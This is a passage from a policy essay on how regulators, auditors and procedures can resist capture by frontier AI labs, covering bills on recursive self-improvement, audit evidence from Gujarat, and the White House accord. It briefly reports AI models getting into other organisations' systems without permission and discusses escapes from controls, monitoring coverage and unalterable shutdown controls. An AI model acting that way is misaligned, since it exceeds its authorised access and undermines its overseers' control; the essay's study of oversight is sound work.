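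Someone would therefore have to decide whether the guardrails were good enough and whether to approve each activity, and "adequately safe" raises the same kinds of question. The ban does change the default. Self-improving models stay illegal until the agency acts, so missing information and delay both count against the lab, as they did for Oklo. The labs would gain a great deal from an early finding that the guardrails were in place. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, and not on requests from AI executives, and drafting it that way does help against capture.

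The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, goes further. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

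The number of operations is a true rule, but the conditions for ending the pause leave room for discretion. Whether the department is "fully staffed" depends on how many posts Congress funds and whom the president nominates to lead it. A president who wanted the pause to end could declare a small department complete, while legislators who wanted it to continue could refuse to fund the last posts. After the pause, companies would need a charter. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get final approval before releasing them to the public. So the rule would cover the pause, and case-by-case decisions would follow.

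The bill is even vaguer about automated research. It also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement and that banning this trait would outlaw the frontier labs' current models. In their press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI".

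That reading is plausible, but a lab could argue that a system automates "the process" of research only if it runs the whole process, and that its own doesn't, because an employee approves each step. It could add that METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is uncertain and in any case not "great". The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Prosecutors would be reluctant to seek such penalties against a whole industry under an ambiguous phrase. They would have to choose whom to charge and when, and the labs would have a strong incentive to negotiate with them. A flat prohibition with a vague trigger can therefore give officials as much discretion as a licence does, while they publish fewer reasons for their decisions.

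Even the definition of superintelligence seems to have changed during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, including systems that could easily be modified to do so. In Stan's account of the introduced bill, the system has to beat humans in most domains or tasks. A model that only matched human experts in every domain would fall under the first definition but not the second. There is no sign that the labs asked for this change, and there may be good reasons for it, but it shows that a few words that hardly anyone reads can change which systems a rule covers.

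Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the Sanders–Casar bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" banning only recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, but when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the broader bill. A shorter bill would need a better definition of recursive self-improvement, since it would have no other provisions to rely on.

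The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is much more modest. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the government to track AI self-improvement. It would not ban anything, so the labs would have less reason to fight over its definitions, and the measurements could help Congress write a workable rule later.

### One rulebook, two supervisors

American banking provides a good test of whether the same rules produce the same treatment. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of them the two alternate regular examinations on a schedule that neither the bank nor the supervisors choose. Both rate the bank from one to five under the same criteria. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two treated the same bank.

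Federal supervisors were consistently tougher than state supervisors. They downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Under federal supervision, banks reported worse loans, held more capital relative to their risks and earned lower returns on their assets. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to their federal counterparts, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government assistance. The leniency therefore seems to have been harmful, rather than just an equally sensible view of the same banks.

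The state supervisors' leniency does not show that the banks had captured them. The study found no support for the theory that officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The leniency seems to have come from giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. Neither is capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition.

The finding is mixed evidence for the fourth premise. Identical written criteria still allowed one supervisor to be much softer than the other, so written rules do not guarantee against leniency. But bank ratings involve judgement about matters such as the quality of management, so they are weaker evidence about a simple numerical limit. The shared criteria also made the gap measurable. If two supervisors each applied their own idea of "adequately safe", they could disagree just as often, and nobody could tell which of them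 was lenient.

### What Indian inspectors knew

A rule can also do harm by stopping officials from using what they know. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The pollution limits were fixed, but the regulator normally chose which plants to inspect. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them.

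Plants that got the additional inspections complied only slightly more often than the others, probably because random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. The researchers then built a model of the regulator's choices and estimated it with data from the experiment. They estimated that if the regulator chose freely, half of the plants would get less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Inspections that the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

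This is strong evidence that discretion can be worthwhile even where people worry about corruption, although the threefold figure comes from the model and not directly from the experiment. The officials also had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

But the inspectors' discretion was over which plants to inspect. The limit on emissions was the same for every plant, so an inspector who found a plant at five times the limit did not have to decide whether that was "adequately clean". A regulator of AI research would have only a handful of labs to visit, but it would have to choose among thousands of experiments within each one, and having to sample them at random would waste most of its time. It would do better with a fixed limit and the freedom to choose what to inspect.

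### A fixed formula with a flexible input

Behn, Haselmann and Vig's study of German banks found that the banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. The study is usually cited as an argument against letting banks regulate themselves, but it also bears on what counts as a rule. A fixed formula turned each estimate into a capital requirement, and no official judged individual loans, so on paper the system was more rule-like than most licensing.

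The weak point was the bank's own estimate of default risk, which went into the formula. If a realistic estimate for a borrower was 2%, an estimate 25% lower would be 1.5%, and the formula would require less capital even though the bank had followed it. The simpler approach, which still applied to loans not yet moved to the new system, did not use the bank's estimate. It was cruder, because it treated some safe and risky borrowers alike, but a bank could not lower its capital requirement by making its estimates more optimistic.

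Suppose a law required a lab to stop an automated research project once AI systems did more than half of the work. The threshold would be exact, but the measured share would come from something like Anthropic's ratings of its own research. The lab would decide which records to count and which model did the rating, so outsiders could not easily check whether a project had crossed the threshold.

### When firms' choices reveal their costs

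Discretion lets officials use information that was not available to the people who wrote a rule, and it can also let them learn from what companies do. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a regulator that knows how much a safeguard would benefit the public but not how much it would cost each firm. If the regulator chooses a rule, it sets the requirement first and the firms comply. If it chooses a standard, the firms act first, and the regulator observes them before deciding what everyone must do. A firm that did too little must then add the safeguard, usually at a higher cost.

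Suppose a safeguard is worth 50 to the public and costs a lab either 20 or 80, and the regulator thinks the lower cost has a probability of 70%. A rule that requires the safeguard gains 30 if the cost is low and loses 30 if it is high, so its expected value is 12. More generally, the rule is worth imposing if:

probability of low cost > (high cost − benefit) ÷ (high cost − low cost)

Here the right-hand side is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%.

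Now suppose there is only one lab, the regulator uses a standard, and adding the safeguard after the system exists costs an additional 40. A low-cost lab that did nothing at first would need to spend 60 to comply, which is more than the 50 the public would gain. A regulator weighing total costs and benefits would therefore excuse the lab. The lab can foresee this, so it does nothing, and the standard has no effect. The lab avoids the safeguard without offering favours or lying, because moving first made strict enforcement too expensive. The FAA was in a similar position when it faced 40 sets of finished 787 wings.

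With many small firms, the result can be reversed. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to cost nearly every firm 20 or nearly every firm 80. A rule requiring it would gain 30 half of the time and lose 30 the other half, for an expected value of zero. Under a standard, most firms with low costs would install the safeguard early to avoid paying more later, and no single firm could change the regulator's conclusion by holding out. The regulator would see whether costs were low and require the safeguard only if they were. The expected gain would be 15, less whatever the firms that waited spent on late changes.

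Kotowski and colleagues therefore find standards relatively better when late adjustment is cheap and the regulator is very unsure about firms' costs, and relatively worse when a few firms are large enough to influence the result. Frontier AI is a mixed case because the regulator is very unsure about labs' costs, but there are only a few labs, and putting people back into a research system already built around autonomous agents would be expensive.

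Their model overstates how well rules resist strategic behaviour. It treats a rule as immune because the regulator sets it from public information and always enforces it. In reality, labs can lobby over the draft, and regulators sometimes retreat from an announced requirement when compliance turns out to be expensive, as the NRC did with its inspection deadline at Davis-Besse.

### When uncertainty keeps firms from investing

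In *Rule versus Discretion*, Montagnes and Wolton (2017) look at a different drawback of not setting regulation in advance. A firm must decide whether to enter a new market before anyone knows how harmful its product will be. Under a rule, the government fixes the level of regulation in advance. Under discretion, an official sets it after the firm has invested and the harm has become clear.

An official who decides case by case can match the regulation to the harm, which a fixed rule cannot do. But once a firm has spent its money, the official no longer has a reason to worry about whether firms will invest. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and would earn $12 billion if the product proves harmless and the official imposes nothing, or $4 billion if it proves harmful and the official is strict. If both are equally likely, the firm expects to earn $8 billion and doesn't invest. It would invest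 under a moderate rule that left it with $10.5 billion in either case. That rule would be too strict for a harmless product and too lenient for a harmful one, but the public might still prefer it to having no product.

This advantage arises mainly when firms don't know whether they will be regulated at all, because an official cannot make up for strictness in bad cases by being more lenient than "no regulation" in good ones. If some regulation is certain and only its strictness is in doubt, discretion can be better even for investment. In some markets, the right level of strictness rises more and more slowly as harm increases, so discretion can be less strict on average than a fixed rule. For example, an official might set strictness at 0.4 for a mildly harmful product and 0.7 for a very harmful one, an average of 0.55, while a rule designed for the average product would set it at 0.6.

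In the model, a government that wants investment may do better still by appointing an official who cares more about business profits than it does. In the example, such an official might leave a harmless product unregulated and regulate a harmful one so that the firm still makes $9 billion. The firm would again expect $10.5 billion and would invest, but only a harmful product would now be regulated. An outsider who saw the official repeatedly go easy on a company might call it capture, even though the government chose the official for the public's benefit. Montagnes and Wolton therefore warn that measuring a firm's direct influence requires first working out what policy would have been without that influence.

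This arrangement fails if the government can replace the lenient official with a strict one as soon as the firm has invested. Firms would expect that and not invest. Protecting officials from dismissal is usually described as a defence against political pressure to be lenient, but it can also keep a promise of leniency credible.

In automated AI research, the certainty that a fixed rule gives investors is valuable if the government wants more investment. Deterring some investment is less of a drawback, and could even be the aim, if the government is considering limits because research may already be moving too fast. Investors also need to believe that the rule will last, which is doubtful when the technology may be unrecognisable in two years.

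### When the fourth premise holds

A rule resists capture best when it depends on a fact that someone other than the lab can measure. Computing power is close to such a fact. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, they reach a threshold of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, so an inspector who knows how many chips a lab has and how long they ran can tell roughly whether it could have crossed that threshold. "Fully automated" is a much worse trigger, since the lab decides what counts as a step and who approves it. A duty to report every test in which a model escaped its controls falls in between. The lab is the first to know about an escape, but its employees know too, and hiding one is a clear breach if it comes out.

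A fixed rule can also be captured while it is being drafted. Public comments give opponents a chance to expose a definition that favours the regulated companies, but only if they have the expertise to recognise one. Congress can write definitions with far less of a public record than an agency needs, so a statutory ban is not automatically safer than an agency's rule. Once the rule is in force, it will resist capture only if nobody can waive it quietly. Officials who can grant exemptions, or decide that a pause has served its purpose, have the same kind of power as officials applying a case-by-case standard.

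Every rule about AI abilities becomes less useful as models improve. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a threshold that was sensible at the start may be meaningless by the end. An expiry date would force a new decision, but it would also give the labs another chance to influence the drafting. Rules about records and disclosure should stay useful for longer, because a regulator will still want the logs whatever the models can do.

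The premise that fixed rules resist capture better therefore holds fairly well for a limit on computing power, a requirement to keep records or a deadline for reporting incidents. It fails for a rule whose key term the labs helped to define or whose key number only they can produce. Even the rules for which it holds can't be used to determine whether a run is "adequately safe". A limit on computing power would stop some harmless runs and allow some dangerous ones, and a government that found this unacceptable would have to let someone judge individual cases.

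## Private auditors and verifiers of AI labs

A government could leave some judgments about whether a training run is "adequately safe" to private auditors, who can offer higher salaries than an agency and hire faster. The United States has taken a first step by getting labs to promise to hire auditors. Whether auditors resist capture better than officials depends largely on who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work.

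### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. They came from Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Greg Brockman), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (Elon Musk). The text runs to fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It contains four commitments:

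1. Run internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working as intended.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

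The wording about hacking followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

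The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would check. A lab might be tempted to ask its new auditor to help write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm that helped design a lab's controls may not judge them objectively. She also objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain if accreditation became the norm, but the accord's four commitments do leave these questions open.

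The scope of the audits is a bigger problem. An auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the lab decides what the controls are intended to do. If a lab designs its monitoring system to review 1% of its AI agents' actions, an auditor who confirms that it does so has satisfied the accord, even if 1% is far too little. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor. It doesn't mention automated AI research, so a lab could reasonably leave that out of the auditor's contract.

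The auditors would report to a committee of the lab's own board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to share the auditors' findings with the government or the public. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the deal "morally binding" but that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

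Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, whose members might not be very independent of the industry either. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the accord, which asks labs to do more than federal law did. The risk of capture may come later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signatories as writing that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 feared that labs' voluntary commitments would become the starting point for law. If Congress copied the accord word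 for word, "operating as intended" would become the legal test.

### When a lab interprets its own promise

California's SB 53 already requires labs to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. A vague sentence in a framework therefore works much like a vague standard in a statute, except that the regulated company drafted it. This can lead to disputes, as it did in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model release since the law's transparency provisions took effect. The Midas Project said the company "could owe millions in fines" for breaking those provisions.

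OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any such model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Whether OpenAI had broken the law depended on which reading was correct.

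California's attorney general could have sued and let a court decide, but a lawsuit takes much longer than a model release, and in the meantime OpenAI could act on its own reading. The policy had been voluntary for more than two years, and during that time its ambiguities had no legal consequences. A lab that now spotted an ambiguity in its framework would have little reason to remove it, since it could wait and choose the more convenient reading when a case arose.

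Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks the dispute shows the need for trusted outside verifiers. He doesn't say who was right, because he advises an organisation that is preparing a report on how SB 53 is working. He compares the labs to a Walmart that had to publish its accounts but never had them audited. In reality, Walmart's auditors check its accounts against accounting principles that a separate private body writes under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. OpenAI's auditor would have only OpenAI's own framework to check against. When a sentence in it had two meanings, the auditor could either accept its client's reading or start the same argument in private.

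Early drafts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required audits. Ball thinks legislators were probably right to drop the requirement, because the drafts left open who would qualify as an auditor, who would assess the auditors and how they would stay financially independent. The White House accord leaves the same questions open.

### Who picks, pays and licenses the verifier

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose compulsory private oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their scheme, a government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator,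 which would write the detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators.

This works best when a government can measure the outcome. For example, it could compare the private regulators by counting fraudulent bank transactions. Disasters caused by training runs will probably be far too rare for such a comparison, so a government would struggle to tell a good regulator from a lucky one. Hadfield and Clark also allow outcomes based on principles, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate. Such a principle is a standard, and someone would again have to decide what it meant.

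*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary alternative. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify labs, and labs that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give labs little reason to submit automated AI research to scrutiny, because it would not cover a model escaping during an internal experiment, where no customer had misused anything.

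Ball's 2026 essay describes a narrower body that would verify that labs keep their own safety promises and report both publicly and privately. An insurer might refuse to cover a lab that didn't pass. Insurers have a reason to want an honest verifier because they lose money when their clients cause harm, but their losses stop at the policy limit. With a limit of $1 billion, an insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one.

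Ball warns that the industry could capture the verifiers and make them less rigorous, that verifiers and labs might lobby together for regulations that keep out new companies, and that verification could become box-ticking. He discloses that he is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes this kind of private governance, advises the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute without pay, and holds a small stake in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up.

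In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerages fund and the SEC oversees. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and industry would probably provide most of the funding. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before a lab could deploy it in the United States. The body would develop its first tests in consultation with the labs and later build secret ones of its own.

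Within days, the White House was reviewing a proposal for such a private body, based on FINRA, according to CFR. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Amodei instead favours a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

A review before release would also come late for automated AI research. A lab could use a model internally for months to design its successor, and the standards body would first see that model 30 days before customers did. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary, but it would need to know what was happening inside them to judge when a slowdown was necessary.

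| Design | Who picks the verifier? | Who pays? | Who licenses it? | Who can get rid of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The lab | The lab, presumably | Nobody | The lab |
| Hadfield and Clark | The lab, from those with a licence | The lab | Government | The lab, by switching; government, by withdrawing the licence |
| Ball's certifiers | The lab, if it opts in | The lab, presumably | Government | The lab, by switching or opting out; government, by ending its authorisation |
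| Hassabis | Nobody, since there is only one | Mostly the industry | Government oversees it | Government |

Under every design except Hassabis's, a lab that disliked a finding could take its business elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how many clients a verifier has. Suppose that a critical report always costs the verifier that client, and that a false clean report costs it its licence, and so all its clients, if the government finds out. If it has n clients who pay the same, honesty is the more profitable choice when:

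chance of discovery > 1 ÷ n

A firm with 50 clients has a financial incentive to be honest if the chance of discovery is above 2%. But if three specialist firms split the six companies that signed the accord evenly, each would have two clients, and the chance of discovery would have to be above 50% to give them the same incentive. A big auditing firm with hundreds of other customers would have more to lose from a scandal, though it would probably know less about frontier AI. The calculation assumes that verifiers care only about money, and many of them don't.

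### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to protect auditors comes from the regulation of industrial pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied inspectors in Gujarat and showed the value of letting officials choose which plants to visit. They also ran an experiment on private auditors there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

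The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

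In the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so lack of skill was not the main cause of the false reports.

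The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. This suggests that honest reports had an effect partly because the regulator acted on them.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking would achieve alone. But it shows that private auditors can produce almost worthless reports when companies choose and pay them. A regulator relying on the ordinary audits would have thought nearly all the plants complied, when most did not.

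### Could the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

None of the AI designs assigns auditors at random. Hassabis's design comes closest to central payment, because labs would fund one body instead of hiring their own auditors. A single lab could not punish a critical report by switching auditors, although the labs together might still press for a smaller budget. Hadfield and Clark's government audits would provide some rechecking. The accord has no random assignment, central payment or rechecking. Nobody has proposed to pay AI auditors according to how accurate their findings are.

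In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for protecting auditors' independence. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts that stop labs from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, like the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. They say alternatives to labs paying their auditors need urgent study. Many of the contributors, including Ball, work for or advise organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit if audits became widespread, although most of these safeguards would make auditors' work harder.

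Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance that audits could provide, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the lab only at the highest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor today could therefore be fooled much as the FAA was over MCAS, even if the lab had no influence over the auditor.

Smoke measurements are easier to recheck than AI tests, because a second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the numbers. If two teams test a model for the ability to run AI research and only one finds it, the other team may have been dishonest, unlucky or less skilled. A government could at least require auditors to keep full records and a copy of the model as tested, so that another team could repeat the work. It could also plant known faults in a test system and see which auditors reported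 them. These measures would reveal auditors who weren't trying, though they wouldn't settle whether a model was safe.

Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified auditors and many of them know the people they would be judging. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top labs. METR, which investigated OpenAI's hacking incident, takes no money from frontier labs. But the spouse of one of the lead outside investigators joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (after the investigation ended, according to METR), and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. These ties don't show that METR softened a finding, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. But they do mean that central payment would solve only part of the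 problem, since the group loyalty Kwak described in banking doesn't depend on fees.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally also wouldn't make a lab's staff more willing to talk to them, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff less willing.

### A second body to capture

Private verifiers have advantages over a government agency. They don't have to follow the federal pay scale, they can change their tests without a public rulemaking, and they could have much more money. Ball estimates, largely from an AI model's analysis of SEC data, that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. A fee of 0.1% would give the auditor of a lab with $50 billion in revenue $50 million a year, more than three times CAISI's whole budget for 2026. Hadfield and Clark add that competition would push private regulators to invent better tools for monitoring AI, which they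 think the public sector is unlikely to build.

But competition for labs' business can also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat. A government that relies on private verifiers to assess labs still has to assess the verifiers. If it lacks the skill to tell whether a lab's tests are any good, it may not be able to tell whether an auditor's are either. The industry would then have two bodies to influence, and capturing either might be enough. A lab could win over its auditor, or persuade the agency to license lenient auditors.

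Judging auditors takes less work than auditing every lab, because an agency can recheck a sample. If it repeated one audit in ten and withdrew the licence of any audit firm that had hidden a serious problem, the calculation above implies that leniency would still be profitable for a firm with two clients but not for one with 20. A small number of verifiers with few clients each would therefore need far more rechecking than the accountants of public companies do.

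FINRA is evidence that industry funding can pay for a large regulator. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a newsletter essay that attacks Hassabis's plan, reports that FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, more than half of it regulatory fees from member firms. But the essay also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. This is weak evidence of capture, because there may have been few violations or the SEC may have handled the serious cases, though Tuch himself called self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

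Tech Trenches wants the body to be publicly funded, its tests to be independent from the first day, and a law or public rulemaking to govern how it sets the threshold for a "frontier" model. The last proposal addresses anticompetitive capture. As training methods improve, smaller companies will reach any fixed threshold, and the big labs would have a reason to oppose raising it. Hassabis says the body would update its benchmarks regularly and exempt models below the frontier, but he leaves the updates to the body.

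Public funding would shift control of the auditors' budget from labs to politicians, who have used such control before. In 1998, Senator Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget, and the NRC then became more concerned about burdens on companies. A levy fixed by law for several years would give both labs and politicians less power. Each lab would pay a set share of its revenue or computing costs into a common fund, whatever the auditors found, and neither labs nor legislators could easily cut the funding after a critical report.

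Private verification can also be worse than none, because an official who would be cautious about a lab's unchecked claims may approve the run without further questions after seeing a clean audit report. A government can reduce this danger by hiring verifiers to establish facts, such as how much of a lab's research its AI systems do unsupervised, and leaving an official to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Boeing's delegates often did both jobs, which made it harder for the FAA to distinguish engineering findings from the company's own judgement.

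## Procedures that protect a discretionary regulator

Even if honest auditors establish the facts, an official still has to decide whether a training run is "adequately safe". Legislators can leave that decision to officials but require procedures that make favours harder to do and easier to notice. Moss and Carpenter think American agencies' existing procedures, such as open rulemaking and review by courts, have prevented the worst kinds of capture, though they say research on prevention is still at an early stage.

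A hypothetical case shows how such procedures might work for AI. A lab applies for permission to spend 60 days and $180 million training a model, with AI agents choosing the experiments. Each day the agents would propose changes to the training methods, try them on small copies of the model and apply the best ones to the main run. Employees would read a daily summary and could stop the run. The regulator's only information about the agents comes from the lab's own tests.

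### A fixed minimum and a default of refusal

Legislators could set minimum requirements that officials may tighten but not relax. For this run, the minimum might include complete logs, a shutdown control that the agents can't alter and no connection to the open internet. An official could add a limit on how many changes the agents make between human reviews, but could not waive the logs. The lab would therefore gain nothing on these points by winning over the agency's staff.

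Weak enforcement can undermine a minimum standard, as the FAA's leniency towards Southwest Airlines showed. Officials may also come to treat the minimum as all they can reasonably ask for. And a big lab could put its competitors at a disadvantage by pressing the regulator to add conditions beyond the minimum that only the big lab can afford to meet.

Above the minimum, the law must specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a default of refusal, the run stays illegal until the lab shows it is safe. Suppose, as in the soft-capture example, that a "safe" result from the lab's test reduces the chance of a hazard only from 30% to 22%. If the highest acceptable chance is 5%, officials must refuse. The lab would need six independent results of that quality, or one from a test that is right 90% of the time.

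A default of refusal therefore puts the lab at a disadvantage when the regulator lacks information, which weakens the main channel of influence in the argument about AI labs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe a similar incentive in drug regulation, where companies facing a possible veto have reason to test more than they otherwise would. Companies with other drugs in development also want to keep the regulator's good opinion because it can bring faster approvals.

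The burden of proof can shift in practice without any change in the law, as it did at Davis-Besse. It would also shift if the law treated a regulator's missed deadline as approval. Officials who don't want to refuse may also approve a run in return for a promise of later tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The lab should therefore have to finish each test before starting the stage of training it concerns.

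### Reasons and precedents

A regulator that publishes its reasons has to say what evidence it relied on and why one case differs from another. If it refused a run in March because nobody had tested the shutdown control, it would have to explain why it approved in June a run with an untested control. Published reasons make favours to a single lab easier to spot. They also give "adequately safe" a more definite meaning, so critics who suspect capture can check later decisions against it.

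With their final decisions, Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish a table explaining why they accepted some comments and rejected others. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on how AI regulators can acquire expertise, recommends the practice for its transparency but gives no evidence that it has reduced capture. An AI regulator could include its own specialists' objections in such a table.

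Officials can easily stop a regulator from publishing its findings if it does so only by custom. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out an executive order. A statutory duty to publish would be harder to suspend, though officials could still redact the most useful parts.

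Precedents can also spread a mistake. If the regulator is too lenient with one lab, the others will ask for the same treatment. Old decisions lose relevance quickly as models improve, so the regulator could let each precedent expire after a year unless it published new reasons for keeping it.

### A funded opponent with access to the file

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) begins its case for bringing in an outside group with a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies or a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to the same companies, or hired many inspectors from the industry. These conditions help a regulator and a company learn to cooperate, but also to collude. An AI regulator would oversee a few companies in one industry and would probably recruit from them.

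Agencies often respond to the risk of capture by rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion. Ayres and Braithwaite object that both remedies also make useful cooperation harder. They propose "tripartism", which gives a public-interest group access to all the regulator's information, a seat at negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. In their simplest example, workplace safety, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report and can pursue enforcement if the inspector doesn't.

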